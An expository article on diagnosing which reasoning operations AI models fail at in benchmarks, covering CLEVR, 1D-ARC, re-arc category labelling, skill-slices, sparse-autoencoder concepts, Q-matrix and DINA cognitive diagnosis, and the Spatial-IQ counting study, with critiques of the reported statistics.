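*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains about a million questions on 100,000 computer-drawn images of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each question is labelled with a program that computes the answer from a list of the objects in the image, which is more detailed than a category name. The program for "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" is a chain of seven functions, each applied to the result of the one before. The table shows this program run on an image with a small brown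 cube at the front, a grey cylinder behind it, and a large brown cube at the back.

| Step | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | scene | All three objects |
| 2 | filter_shape(cylinder) | The set containing the cylinder |
| 3 | unique | The cylinder itself (an error if the set doesn't hold exactly one object) |
| 4 | relate(behind) | The set containing the large cube |
| 5 | filter_shape(cube) | The same set, since its only member is a cube |
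| 6 | unique | The large cube |
| 7 | query_color | Brown |

The question's type is the last function to run, here query_color. The category therefore reflects only one of the seven steps, though a mistake in any of them could lead a model to the wrong answer.

A model could also get the question right without taking every step. Both cubes are brown, so a model that ignores "behind the cylinder" and reports the colour of any cube gives the correct answer. The team uses the term "effective question" for the shortest program that still produces the right answer. Here it has four steps. On questions about an object's attributes, accuracy didn't depend on the length of the full program, but it fell as the effective question got longer. The designers could find the unnecessary steps because their labels are programs, which they could shorten and run again.

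Scores for each question type need to be compared with what a model can achieve without the image. On counting questions, always giving the most common answer scored 35%, a network that read only the question scored 42%, and the best network that also saw the image scored 52%. On questions about whether two objects share an attribute, such as size, every model scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Yet the best network could often identify a single object's attributes, correctly answering 93% of attribute questions that involved one spatial relation, such as "left of". This fell to 78% when the question instead required finding objects that shared an attribute with another. Johnson and colleagues suspected that the models couldn't keep one object's attributes in memory while examining another. That would explain both results, but the breakdown alone doesn't prove it.

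Zhang and his colleagues recount that by 2019, other researchers had done well on CLEVR with systems that translate each question into a program and run it. Johnson and his colleagues had warned that a system with hand-written knowledge of CLEVR's small world might do well on CLEVR but fail on real photographs.

### A failure with a known cause

1D-ARC, which Xu and colleagues published in 2024, applies this kind of labelling to ARC-style puzzles, as the ConceptARC-100 generator does for ConceptARC. Each grid in 1D-ARC is a single row of cells. The dataset has 50 tasks for each of 18 rule types, such as moving a block, filling it in or recolouring it by size. Every task has three demonstration pairs and one test input.

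Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, tested a solver that represents each object as a list of 4,096 numbers encoding its colour, centre and shape. The solver tries several ways of grouping cells into objects and looks for the simplest set of actions, chosen from a fixed stock, that turns the input objects into the output objects. It then learns which objects each action applies to and applies the actions to the test input. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with earlier results for GPT-4.

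| Rule type | Solver | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | 12 | 70 |
| Mirror | 28 | 20 |
| Recolour by size comparison | 32 | 20 |
| Padded fill | 46 | 26 |
| Move dynamic | 90 | 22 |
| Each of the other 13 types | 96–100 | 24–88 |

The solver scored 83.1% overall, averaging 98% on 14 puzzle types and about 30% on the other four. It didn't score between 46% and 90% on any type.

Joffe and Eliasmith attribute the failures on Flip and Mirror to the list of actions, which includes recolouring, moving and reshaping but not reflection. This diagnosis is much firmer than the suspicion about memory in CLEVR, because anyone can see that reflection is missing from the list. The most direct check would be to add reflection and run the 100 tasks again.

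A solver that lacks an operation can still get some of the tasks that use it right. The solver found actions that reproduced all the demonstrations in 90% of Mirror tasks, but it got only 28% of the test grids right. For example, suppose a row changes from red-blue-blue to blue-blue-red. This could be a reflection, or the red cell could have moved two places right and the blue block one place left. Both descriptions fit, but the moves give the wrong answer if the next blue block is longer.

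GPT-4 did even worse than the solver on Mirror, yet Flip was its second-best type. GPT-4 has no list of actions to inspect, so its 20% on Mirror can't be explained in the same way. Only some of the solver's failures have a clear cause. The solver can't handle rules that require comparing objects, which probably explains its failures on recolouring by size comparison. Its failures on padded fill are harder to explain, because it reproduced every demonstration and still failed more than half the tests.

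The same solver does far worse on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles people designed individually. It solved 10.8% of the public training tasks and 3.0% of the public evaluation tasks. Its actions cover most of what 1D-ARC's 18 types require, but Joffe and Eliasmith say they are too few for ARC, where the solver also can't apply a chain of actions to one object. It may again fail some tasks because it lacks reflection, but ARC has no labels showing which tasks require it.

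## How are operation labels added to a benchmark that has none?

If a puzzle's designer didn't record the operations it requires, someone else has to infer them. They can use a program that produces the puzzle, a written solution, or the activity inside a model as it reads the question. The most detailed attempt to label ARC started from programs.

### Reading labels from code

ARC has only a few grid pairs for each task. Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, wrote a generator for each of the 400 public training tasks. The collection, re-arc, can produce at least 10,000 different examples of each task by varying whatever the task's rule leaves open, such as the grid size or the number of objects. Each task also has a verifier, a separate program that computes the correct output for a valid input grid and can therefore filter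 out faulty examples.

*A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (Ingram and Merritt, 2025) uses the generators to sort the 400 tasks into nine categories. The examples below illustrate the category definitions.

| Code | Category | Tasks | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Spatial topology | 108 | Draw a line that connects two matching cells |
| C1 | Colour transform | 99 | Turn every grey object blue |
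| S1 | Local spatial change | 52 | Reflect the grid |
| S2 | Global spatial change | 38 | Tile the output with copies of the input |
| C2 | Colour pattern | 28 | Colour a shape to match a template |
| A2 | Packing | 28 | Place objects so that none overlap |
| L1 | Set logic | 21 | Keep the cells that two panels share, as in 0520fde7 |
| K1 | Scaling | 7 | Double the size of the grid |
| A1 | Iteration | 5 | Repeat a change until it has no further effect |
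| – | Ambiguous | 14 | |

A program assigns the labels by reading the last 15 lines of a generator, looking for particular functions and going down a list of rules until one matches. If the code that draws the output uses the function box, the task is labelled S3 (topology). If it only fills regions with colour, the task is labelled C1. Rules for loops, set operations and scaling come next, with reflection and rotation near the bottom. A generator that contains both box and a loop is therefore labelled as topology rather than iteration. Each task gets only one label. For 0520fde7 the label is L1, which covers the intersection but not the splitting, aligning or recolouring.

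The program agreed with Ingram and Merritt's own labels on 39 of 40 tasks, or 97.5%, after they had revised its rules 21 times and corrected four of their labels. It also got all eight unseen tasks right in a final test, but a program with 70% accuracy would do that about 6% of the time. Ingram and Merritt also give 97.5% as the accuracy for the whole collection, which is too high. If ten of the 386 labels are wrong and 14 tasks have no label, the program is right on 376 of 400 tasks, or 94%.

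The 14 ambiguous tasks mostly exposed gaps in the rules, such as a missing rule for cropping. Ingram and Merritt placed all 14 by hand and concluded that nine categories are enough. But they put five in packing, including one where the output's size depends on the number of cells in the input and one that maps background colours to patterns. Neither seems to involve fitting objects together without overlaps, so they may have used packing for tasks that fit no other category.

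Ingram and Merritt assigned their own labels by reading the same generators, so the 97.5% measures how well a program can reproduce their reading of Hodel's code, not whether people who solve the puzzles would group them the same way. Ingram and Merritt accept this, and add that another programmer's generators might lead to different categories.

A generator can even misrepresent the operation a solver needs. Hodel often reflected or rotated both grids at the end, only for variety. For some reversible rules, the generator draws the output first and applies the inverse rule to get the input, so the code contains the inverse of what the solver must do. Ingram and Merritt's program uses the order of the functions to discount preparatory and finishing steps, but the verifiers look like a better source. They run from input to output, as a solver does, and half of them make 18 or fewer function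 calls.

The published labels aren't consistent either. Ingram and Merritt list ten tasks as extreme examples of one kind of failure, but six of them have a different category in the full listing at the end of the paper. Their main example of a packing task, 694f12f3, is a topology task in that listing. The name of L1 also changes, from set logic to "Counting" and then "Linguistic". L1 accuracy mostly measures performance on intersections and unions, so reporting it as a model's ability to count would be misleading.

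### Testing the nine categories

To test whether their categories are visible in the puzzles, Ingram and Merritt trained an image classifier, a neural network that predicts a task's category from three demonstration pairs. They held back a fifth of the tasks for testing. The classifier was right on 36.25% of them, compared with 11.1% for random guessing, and on 95.24% of the S3 tasks.

These percentages fit 29 correct answers out of 80, with 20 from the 21 topology tasks and 9 from the other 59. A classifier that answered S3 every time would get 21 right. High accuracy on S3 therefore means little unless we know how often the classifier labels other tasks S3. When Ingram and Merritt used the classifier to label 120 tasks from ARC-AGI-2, it put 82 in S3, 31 in C1, 7 in S2 and none in the other six categories.

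The labels were meant to test Ingram and Merritt's argument that Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, suit some operations better than others. Ingram and Merritt rate each category's "neural affinity" from high to very low. They expect colour changes to be easy, topology to be hard, and iteration and packing to be hardest. Their own Transformer has 1.7 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards. They chose a small one so that unknown training data wouldn't affect the comparison.

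This model solved only two of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, one in S3 and one in C1. A model that fails almost every task will fail in each category roughly in proportion to the category's size, and S3 accounts for 68.3% of the tasks. Ingram and Merritt report that 68.6% of the model's failures fell in low-affinity categories, as they had predicted, but neither this figure nor the two solved tasks are evidence that topology is harder.

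Ingram and Merritt also trained the model further on one re-arc task at a time, with 400 examples for each. This worked for 302 of the 400 tasks. On 210 of the 302, the model then got more than 80% of cells right but fewer than 10% of whole grids. They call this a compositional gap, meaning that the model has learned the local patterns but can't combine them into a complete answer.

The cell scores are weak evidence for that. If a rule recolours five cells in a ten-by-ten grid, a model that copies the input gets 95% of cells right but never the whole grid. Ingram and Merritt report no score for copying, although they had rebuilt an earlier version of their software partly because it was biased towards copying. In another of their results, an early version of the model got about 72% of cells right on re-arc and 89% on ARC-AGI-2, but its share of correct grids fell from 2.34% to 0.34%. A model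 is unlikely to understand harder puzzles better, so the higher cell score may mean only that more of each grid was easy to fill in.

Occasional errors in individual cells can also produce the gap between cell and grid scores, even if the model has no special difficulty combining parts. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each cell right, independently of the others, it will correctly complete only about 5% of ten-by-ten grids (0.97 to the power of 100). This is a rough estimate because real errors tend to cluster.

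The results also don't divide neatly by category. After training, the model still got 0% of grids right on nine of the 21 packing tasks in this experiment, while it reached 99.8% on one colour task. Yet three tasks that the full listing places in C1, the supposedly easy category, ended at 0.5% or less. Ingram and Merritt also found that, after training, the model got 58% of grids right on tasks where it had started with more than 85% of cells right, but 8% on tasks where it had started below 70%. They call this affinity too, but here the word refers to the model's earlier score, so the result is not evidence about the nine categories.

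A better test comes from models that other researchers had built. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, trained a separate model, called ViTARC, for each of the 400 re-arc tasks on a million examples. Ingram and Merritt sorted the results by predicted affinity:

| Predicted affinity | Categories | Mean share of test grids solved |
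|---|---|---|
| High | C1 | 77.7% |
| Medium | S1, S2, C2, K1, L1 | 71.1% |
| Low | S3, in two parts | 77.6% and 75.8% |
| Very low | A1, A2 | 51.9% |

The gap between 77.7% and 51.9% is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The rest of the ranking does not hold, because the success rate for topology was about the same as for colour changes and higher than for the medium group. Across all 400 tasks, the correlation between affinity and success was only 0.10. S3 has two parts: puzzles that a model can solve by recognising local patterns, and puzzles that involve tracing paths or relations between objects. Ingram and Merritt's own model solved 5.68% of grids in the pattern puzzles and 0.10% in the path puzzles. A single fully solved task out of 18 accounts for nearly all of the higher average, so the difference is weak evidence that the path puzzles are harder for the model.

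The A1 and A2 result covers 33 tasks that vary widely. One packing task stayed at 0% after a million examples, while another reached 86%. Ingram and Merritt take the first as proof that no amount of data would help, because Transformers can't carry out the search the task requires. Li and colleagues' own results suggest caution. A standard vision Transformer solved 18% of test grids. With the same amount of data, marking the rows and edges of each grid raised this to 66%, and better information about positions and objects raised it to 75%. These gains show that design matters, but also that 18% was not a ceiling.

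Systems built on large language models have since passed the human baseline on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. These systems can work through many steps before they answer, so their results don't rule out a limit on what a Transformer can do in a single pass, but they do show that a 1.7-million-parameter model's failures are a poor guide to what larger systems can achieve.

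### Asking a language model which skills an item needs

Most benchmarks have no generators to read. The team behind *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* asked the language model GPT-4o to solve each item, and took the labels from its solution. The idea is that a skill often becomes apparent only in the working, while a question's wording mostly reveals its subject. The method has four steps:

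1. GPT-4o writes out a solution in which each step uses one skill.
2. It names every skill at several levels of detail, such as visual recognition, symbol identification and treble clef recognition.
3. Software compares the meanings of the names and merges near-duplicates, such as "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation".
4. Items that share a skill form a skill-slice, and the team calculates each model's accuracy on it.

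The team applied this to 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks, 11 of which combine images with text. GPT-4o produced 128,000 different skill names, but after merging, only 332 slices had at least 100 items. In these slices, GPT-4o was on average 16.7% more accurate than Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at identifying traffic signals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained nearly 50% over Claude 3 Opus on many legal skills, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did not improve on its predecessor at understanding legal procedures.

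To check the labels, the team mixed the skills GPT-4o had listed for an item with an equal number of unrelated ones and asked three other models which were relevant. The models judged 94.1% of GPT-4o's skills relevant. In a smaller check of 640 skills, people judged 95.7% relevant and agreed with the models 92.8% of the time. The labels were about equally relevant whether or not GPT-4o had answered the item correctly. In one example, GPT-4o misread two musical notes but still correctly listed reading notes as a skill.

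But relevance is easier to establish than completeness. A broad label such as "visual recognition" is relevant to almost any question about a picture, and unrelated skills are easy to reject. When the team had other models list skills for the same items, the lists overlapped with GPT-4o's but didn't fully match, which suggests GPT-4o misses some skills. The team argues that omissions do no harm if they are random.

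The labeling errors might not be random, and GPT-4o is also one of the models the team compares. Suppose 100 items require counting, but GPT-4o labels only 80 of them as counting items. It solves 56 of those 80 and 4 of the other 20, so its accuracy is 60% on all 100 items but 70% on the counting slice, which contains only the 80 it labeled. Another model that solves 60% of each group would appear ten percentage points worse at counting, even though the two are equally good.

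Two further experiments suggest that the slices contain real information. In one, the team turned single steps into short questions, such as "What are the notes?", and asked each model the same question five times. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills where their slice accuracy was low (correlation −0.675). This test isn't independent of the labeller, because GPT-4o also wrote the questions and judged whether the answers were consistent. It also misses a model that repeats the same wrong answer.

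The other experiment sent each item to whichever of the three models had done best on the skills that item requires, judging by the other items. Accuracy over the 12 benchmarks was about 3% higher than with any one model alone. GPT-4o alone still did better on five of the 12, but the overall gain would be hard to explain if the skill labels were arbitrary.

### Using a model's own activations

Bohacek and colleagues' method, which first appeared in December 2025, doesn't need a written solution. The tool that splits a model's internal activity into concepts is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that keeps only a few of them active at a time. An item then belongs to a concept to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how strongly its text activates it:

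```
score for concept c  =  Σ m_i·s_ci / Σ s_ci
```

Here m_i is the model's score on item i, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s_ci is the average activation of concept c over the text of that item. Suppose a concept's activations on three items are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gets only the first item wrong. Its plain accuracy is 67%, but its score for the concept is 40%, because the concept is most active in the item the model got wrong.

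Bohacek and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on ten benchmarks. It did well on concepts such as going through a sequence in a computer program, and badly on some related to palindromes, dates and the addition sign. Some of these resemble operations, but many concepts are topics or styles of speech. English Premier League football was among the concepts the benchmarks covered most. One of the worst-scoring concepts was adjusting the contrast of images, although the model handles only text, because the concept had activated on things like Photoshop scripts and tutorials. A model may activate the concept of a palindrome because the word appears in a question, whether or not answering requires reversing anything.

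A language model used as a judge classified between 4.9% and 34.5% of Llama's concepts as relevant to any one benchmark. Users can leave out the irrelevant ones, but the breakdown then depends on another model's classifications. Bohacek and colleagues also warn that a concept's score may be low simply because the concept appears in the hardest questions.

The method can detect only concepts that the model already represents in some form, which is a bigger problem for finding missing operations. If a model had no internal feature for reflection, the method would have no reflection category in which to measure its weakness. An autoencoder from another model might supply that category. Bohacek and colleagues tried this with an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and found similar strengths and weaknesses in Llama.

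### Cost, repeatability and circularity

Once an autoencoder exists, activations are the source of labels that needs the least compute, because reading them adds little to what running the benchmark already takes. But the evaluator needs access to a model's internals, which companies don't give for most commercial systems. Skill-slices work with any model that returns answers, but GPT-4o has to write a full solution for every item. Asking it only for a list of skills takes less compute and produced 6.3 labels per item on average, compared with 10 from the solutions. Ingram and Merritt's rules take almost no compute to run, but they rely on 400 generators that Hodel had already written, each typically about 40 lines long.

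Code also gives the most repeatable labels, since the same rules always produce the same labels for the same generators. The contradictions in Ingram and Merritt's paper therefore probably come from different versions of their labels. Skill-slices depend on a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and a newer model might divide the same solution differently. Activation scores are stable when the items change a little. When Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, dropping a random fifth of the items each time, the standard deviation of the model's scores was only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the autoencoder makes more difference. Llama's autoencoder has a concept for explaining how long something takes, but the nearest concept in Gemma's covers dates and sequences of numbers, so the two share themes but not exact categories.

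Skill-slices have the best evidence of agreement with people, but those people judged labels that a model had proposed. A stricter test would have two people write their own labels for the same items, without seeing each other's or the model's, and then compare all three sets. For ARC, the two people could work from the grids alone, which would also show how far Ingram and Merritt's categories depend on Hodel's code.

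Circularity is harder to avoid when the labels come from a model that is also being tested. For skill-slices, the simplest remedy is to leave the labeling model out of the comparison. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) uses a similar safeguard because it groups items mainly by which models fail them, so a model's own failures could create the category in which it then scores badly. The paper builds the groups from 17 of its 18 models and tests whether those groups predict the omitted model's failures.

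Saban left one model out and used the results of the most similar remaining model to predict which groups it would mostly fail. These predictions reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the models. But the groups aren't operations. Most mix items from several benchmarks, and some combine factual questions with programming tasks. GPT-5.4 generated each group's name from five examples. Leaving a model out makes the test of the groups fairer, but it doesn't show that the names are right.

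Random labelling mistakes make categories look more alike. Suppose a model solves 20% of counting items and 80% of everything else, and 30% of the items labelled as counting don't belong there. Its counting score will be 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38% instead of 20%. If a large gap between categories appears despite such mistakes, the real gap is probably larger. Mistakes that follow a model's own weaknesses are more dangerous because they can create a gap between two equally good models, as in the GPT-4o counting example.

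## What happens when one item needs several operations?

Suppose 60 items in a puzzle benchmark require reflecting a shape, and 40 of them also require counting. A model has mastered reflection but not counting. It slips on 10% of the items whose required operations it has mastered, and it guesses right on 5% of the others. It should solve 18 of the 20 items that need only reflection and 2 of the 40 that need both, or 20 of 60. Its accuracy on the 60 items is 33%, so it looks bad at reflection, although 38 of its 40 errors are on items that also need counting.

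The 33% also depends on how the designers mixed the items. If only 10 of the 60 required counting, the same model would score 76% on A.

Labelling every operation doesn't solve the problem by itself. The skill-slices made from GPT-4o's solutions include each item in the slice for every skill it needs, so one failed item counts against all of those skills. Giving each task a single label, as in Ingram and Merritt's scheme, is no better, because the model may have failed at an unlabelled operation. One could score A only on the 20 items that need nothing else, where the model gets 90%. But this discards two thirds of the data, and many benchmarks have few items that simple.

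### The Q-matrix and the DINA model

School tests have the same difficulty. To work out 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, a student may have to borrow, subtract and simplify, and a wrong answer doesn't show which step went wrong. Specialists in educational testing deal with this by recording the skills each item requires in a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item and a column for each skill. A cell contains 1 if the item requires the skill and 0 if it doesn't. The ARC task 0520fde7 would have a 1 under splitting, aligning, intersecting and recolouring. *Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) traces the Q-matrix to work by Tatsuoka in 1983.

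A cognitive diagnosis model combines this table with people's answers to estimate which skills each person has. One of the simplest is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that an item requires all of its operations together, and the noise consists of slips and lucky guesses. For test-taker i and item j, the model is

```
P(correct) = (1 − s_j)^η_ij · g_j^(1 − η_ij)

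η_ij = α_i1^q_j1 · α_i2^q_j2 · ... · α_iK^q_jK
```

Here q_jk is the Q-matrix entry for item j and operation k, and α_ik is 1 if test-taker i has mastered operation k and 0 otherwise. An operation the item doesn't need has q = 0 and doesn't affect the product, because anything to the power of zero counts as 1. The product η is 1 if the test-taker has mastered every operation the item requires, and 0 otherwise. The chance of a right answer is 1 minus the slip rate s_j if η is 1, and the guess rate g_j if η is 0.

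With a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 5%, the 60 items should produce these numbers of right answers:

| Items | Needs A | Needs B | Mastered both | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 36 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 54 | 20 | 3 | 3 |

The model in the example matches the "only A" column. On an item that needs only A, a model that has mastered A is 18 times as likely to answer correctly as one that hasn't (0.90 against 0.05), and a model that hasn't is 9.5 times as likely to answer incorrectly (0.95 against 0.10). The example model got 18 of these items right and two wrong, so it has almost certainly mastered A. Its 38 errors on the other items aren't evidence against this, because a model without B has a 5% chance of answering them correctly whether or not it has mastered A.

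### Why some items must isolate an operation

The last two columns of the table are identical. A model that can count but not reflect gets the same results as one that can do neither, and adding more items of these two types won't distinguish them. Twenty items that need only counting (B) would, since the first model should solve 18 and the second only 1.

In practice, the analyst usually has to estimate the slip and guess rates from the same answers, which makes the requirements stricter. Gu and Xu's *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) proves that the answers can determine these rates, and the share of test-takers with each profile, exactly when the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

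1. Every operation has at least one item that requires it and nothing else.
2. At least three items require each operation.
3. If one sets aside one single-operation item for each operation, no two operations have the same column of 1s and 0s in the rows that remain.

A test might have one item that requires only operation A, one that requires only B, and 58 that require both. This test meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because only two of its 60 items require one operation without the other.

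Items that isolate one operation can be hard to write. A puzzle about intersecting two panels also requires the solver to find the panels. Even a set of fraction problems that researchers have used for decades has this flaw. Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, point out that of the 11 problems they took from it, every one that requires simplifying, borrowing or separating whole numbers also requires basic subtraction. As in the 60-item example, we can't tell from these problems whether someone who fails at basic subtraction could do the other operations.

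### Diagnosing language models

*From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied cognitive diagnosis to financial knowledge. Three annotators with a background in finance wrote 210 questions, three on each of 70 concepts from China's accountancy exam, and labelled each question with the concepts it needs. The team tested 30 language models. Their method borrows from DINA but doesn't use its formula. It approximates both the table of answers and the Q-matrix using a smaller set of hidden skills, and from these it estimates how well each model knows each concept.

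Gemini 2.5 Pro and one version of ByteDance's Doubao both answered 84% of the questions correctly. Gemini was stronger on leases and contingencies, and Doubao on long-term investment and working capital. GLM4 reached the study's threshold for mastery on the most concepts, 40 of 70 compared with Doubao's 34, but its accuracy was only 63%. GLM4 could have mastered more concepts despite its lower accuracy if its knowledge is unusually patchy. If it got nearly every question right on its 40 concepts, it would have scored only about 14% on the other 30.

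Such profiles rest on little evidence because each concept has only three questions. Kuang and colleagues checked two concepts that their method had marked as not mastered by Claude 3.5, and found that the model had answered all six questions wrong. Five auditors mostly agreed with the labels of those questions, which supports the labels, but a plain breakdown would have shown the same two gaps. The method also reproduced 93.8% of the models' answers, compared with 74.7% for the best alternative, but the team had fitted it to those same answers. A better test would be whether it can predict answers it wasn't fitted to.

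*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) tries to solve the problems that larger benchmarks cause. Classical methods assume a small number of skills because they add up probabilities over every possible profile. Two operations allow four profiles, but 28 allow about 268 million. Benchmarks can also have thousands of items, too many for experts to label conveniently by hand, and developers keep adding new ones.

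Their method starts with a rough Q-matrix made from text. Software converts each question and its solution into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then groups similar items. Each group becomes one skill. The method then alternately updates the models' profiles, the Q-matrix, and the slip and guess rates. It updates the profiles and the matrix one entry at a time so that it never has to list all the profiles. The method can use the models' answers to revise the skills assigned from the text. For example, the text-based grouping had placed a problem about the shortest distance from a point to a curve under "range of functions". Based on the models' answers, the method added "solve equations", which the written solution does require.

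Liu and her colleagues first tested the method on simulated data that followed the DINA model exactly. With 30 skills, 1,000 items, 500 simulated models, and slip and guess rates of 30%, the method got 98% of mastery entries right but recovered the complete profile for only 58% of the models. Doubling the number of items raised the share of complete profiles recovered to 93%.

They then analysed 2,765 language models on 903 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, after removing models and problems with less than 5% correct answers. The 28 skills are a mix of operations, such as solving equations, and topics, such as circles and angles. Average mastery ranged from 0.31 for modular arithmetic to 0.50 for common divisors and for integer constraints.

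The estimated guess rate averaged 15%. A model with every required skill had, on average, only an estimated 53% chance of answering correctly, a slip rate of about 47%, so "mastery" is a weak claim in this analysis. On a single-skill item with these rates, a right answer is only 3.5 times as likely from a model that has mastered the skill as from one that hasn't, compared with 18 times in the invented example. A wrong answer is 1.8 times as likely from a model that hasn't mastered it. Reaching the same confidence therefore takes many more items. Average mastery across skills also ranked the models almost exactly as accuracy did (correlation 0.96), so anything the method adds must come from the differences between skills.

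### Can a model's reasoning supply the Q-matrix?

In November 2026, Zhang, Jin and Xue tested whether labels taken from written solutions, as in the skill-slice method, match an expert's. They used their 11 fraction problems, which already had an expert Q-matrix. Four language models either solved each problem while labelling every step with one of four skills, or wrote the whole Q-matrix directly. The team repeated this 100 times for each combination of model, method and randomness setting, producing 2,000 matrices.

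For each combination, they kept the labels that appeared in at least half of the repetitions. The matrices derived from reasoning steps matched the expert matrix on 80.9% of entries on average, compared with 87.7% for the direct ones, a difference of about three entries out of 44. Both figures are less impressive given that 72.7% of the entries in the expert matrix are 1s, so a table filled entirely with 1s would match it that well. GPT-4o mini was an exception and did better with reasoning steps.

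The steps often left out skills the expert had marked. In the four conditions the team examined in detail, 29 of the 32 disagreements were omissions. Sometimes a model borrowed from the whole number but recorded it in a step labelled as something else. In other cases the expert had labelled the type of problem, while the model labelled only what those particular numbers required. The derived matrices were also less stable, with 41% of entries changing between repetitions, compared with 25% for the direct ones.

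A matrix that overlaps less with the expert's isn't necessarily worse, since the expert could also be wrong. Two statistical checks on the answers of 536 people suggested removing the same three 1s from the expert matrix. One of the matrices derived from reasoning steps fitted those answers about as well as the expert's, although it matched only 81.8% of the expert's entries. The steps also let a reviewer see why a model assigned a label, which is useful even if the first draft needs more correction.

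### When a model can do the parts but not the whole

Even a correct Q-matrix leaves out one kind of failure, in which a model can do two operations separately but not one after the other. For example, it might reflect shapes and count objects reliably, yet lose track of the reflected shape when it has to count its parts.

Accuracy normally drops when an item needs two operations. If each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the other, both will succeed 81% of the time. A model fails to combine operations when its accuracy on these items is well below what its accuracy on each operation predicts. Suppose a model solves 18 of 20 items that need only A, 18 of 20 that need only B, and 2 of 40 that need both. None of DINA's four profiles describes this pattern. With the slip and guess rates used above, the best fits are "only A" and "only B", which are equally likely. Under either profile,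 the model lacks an operation that it performed correctly on 18 of 20 items.

If most of the tested models had this problem, the estimated slip rates for the combined items would rise instead, and the failure would look like carelessness. The 47% slip rate on MATH could partly reflect these failures, along with missing labels and partly learned skills. An analyst could add "A then B" to the Q-matrix as a separate skill, but no item can require it without also requiring A and B, so the matrix would violate Gu and Xu's first condition.

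In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) criticise the "rigid conjunctive logic" of DINA, which gives a test-taker who lacks one of four required skills the same chance of answering correctly as one who lacks all four. More flexible models allow partial credit, and ADeLe's rating scales grade how much of an ability an item demands instead of marking it only 1 or 0. But a model that treats all test-takers with the same skills alike still can't represent one that has the required skills but fails to combine them.

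### Asking for the parts and the whole separately

A more direct approach is to test A, B and their combination on the same item. For 0520fde7, one could ask a solver to mark the shared cells in blue, separately to recolour a finished grid, and then to solve the original task. Separate sets of easy and hard questions can't show whether a model fails the whole of an item whose parts it gets right. Engdahl and colleagues also ran composition tests on their BDH-CQ model.

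*Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, July 2026) uses this design to study counting. Its 3,000 test images show stacks of identical objects, such as boxes or cans. The main question is how many objects are in the stack, including hidden ones that must be there to hold up the others. Nine other questions cover parts of the problem, such as the number of columns, layers and visible objects. Models get each question separately, so they can't reuse an earlier answer.

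The table shows results in per cent for people and four models. The developers of the proprietary models have since released newer ones. The middle column covers only images where the test-taker got both the visible and hidden counts right. The last column gives the share of images where the error in the total equals the sum of the errors in the two counts.

| | Total right | Total right, given both parts right | Errors add up |
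|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.1 | 90.6 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.7 | 88.9 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.8 | 48.0 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.1 | 66.9 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 56.2 | 32.8 |

Qwen and Gemini score similarly on the total but seem to fail in different ways. When Qwen gets both parts right, it nearly always gets the total right, so its main problem is counting the parts. Gemini gets the total wrong in about half of such cases. The last column is further evidence of this difference. When a model counts one visible box too many and its total is also one too high, its answers are at least consistent with adding the parts. Qwen's answers fit this pattern much more often than Gemini's.

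The percentages in the middle column don't compare test-takers on the same images, because each got both parts right on a different set, probably of easier images. The hidden-object question asks for the number of visible objects resting directly on a hidden one. When hidden objects are stacked on each other, which happens in 17.9% of the images, that number is smaller than the number of hidden objects. The mismatch could explain some of Gemini's errors, but is unlikely to explain a failure rate of 52%.

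Rim and colleagues also gave three models the correct values for the parts and asked for the total. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 80.6% for Qwen, from 14.8% to 79.8% for Gemini and from 14.1% to 76.6% for Claude. Gemini can evidently combine the parts when given them, so its 48% looks more like a failure to use the parts when they aren't supplied than an inability to add. The team stresses that the experiment doesn't show how a model counts without this help, since the total is by definition the sum of the visible and hidden objects.

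A model can also get the total right without getting the parts right. The team trained an older Qwen model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, on totals alone, which raised its accuracy on totals from 2.9% to 40.1%. It then got every hidden-object question wrong. It may still have had some information about hidden objects, because training had also taught it to answer with a total, and it repeated the total in reply to 88% of the questions about parts. Training the same model to write out the parts before the total gave 46.7% accuracy on totals and 79.2% on hidden objects.

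Even the separate questions don't fully isolate single operations. Counting visible boxes requires seeing where one box ends and the next begins, and keeping count. When the team gave the objects distinct colours, accuracy on the total rose from 15.0% to 21.5% for Gemini and by similar amounts for Qwen and Claude. Difficulty telling the objects apart therefore explains some of the errors, but most remained after the change.

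## Which operations do models fail at in ARC-style puzzles?

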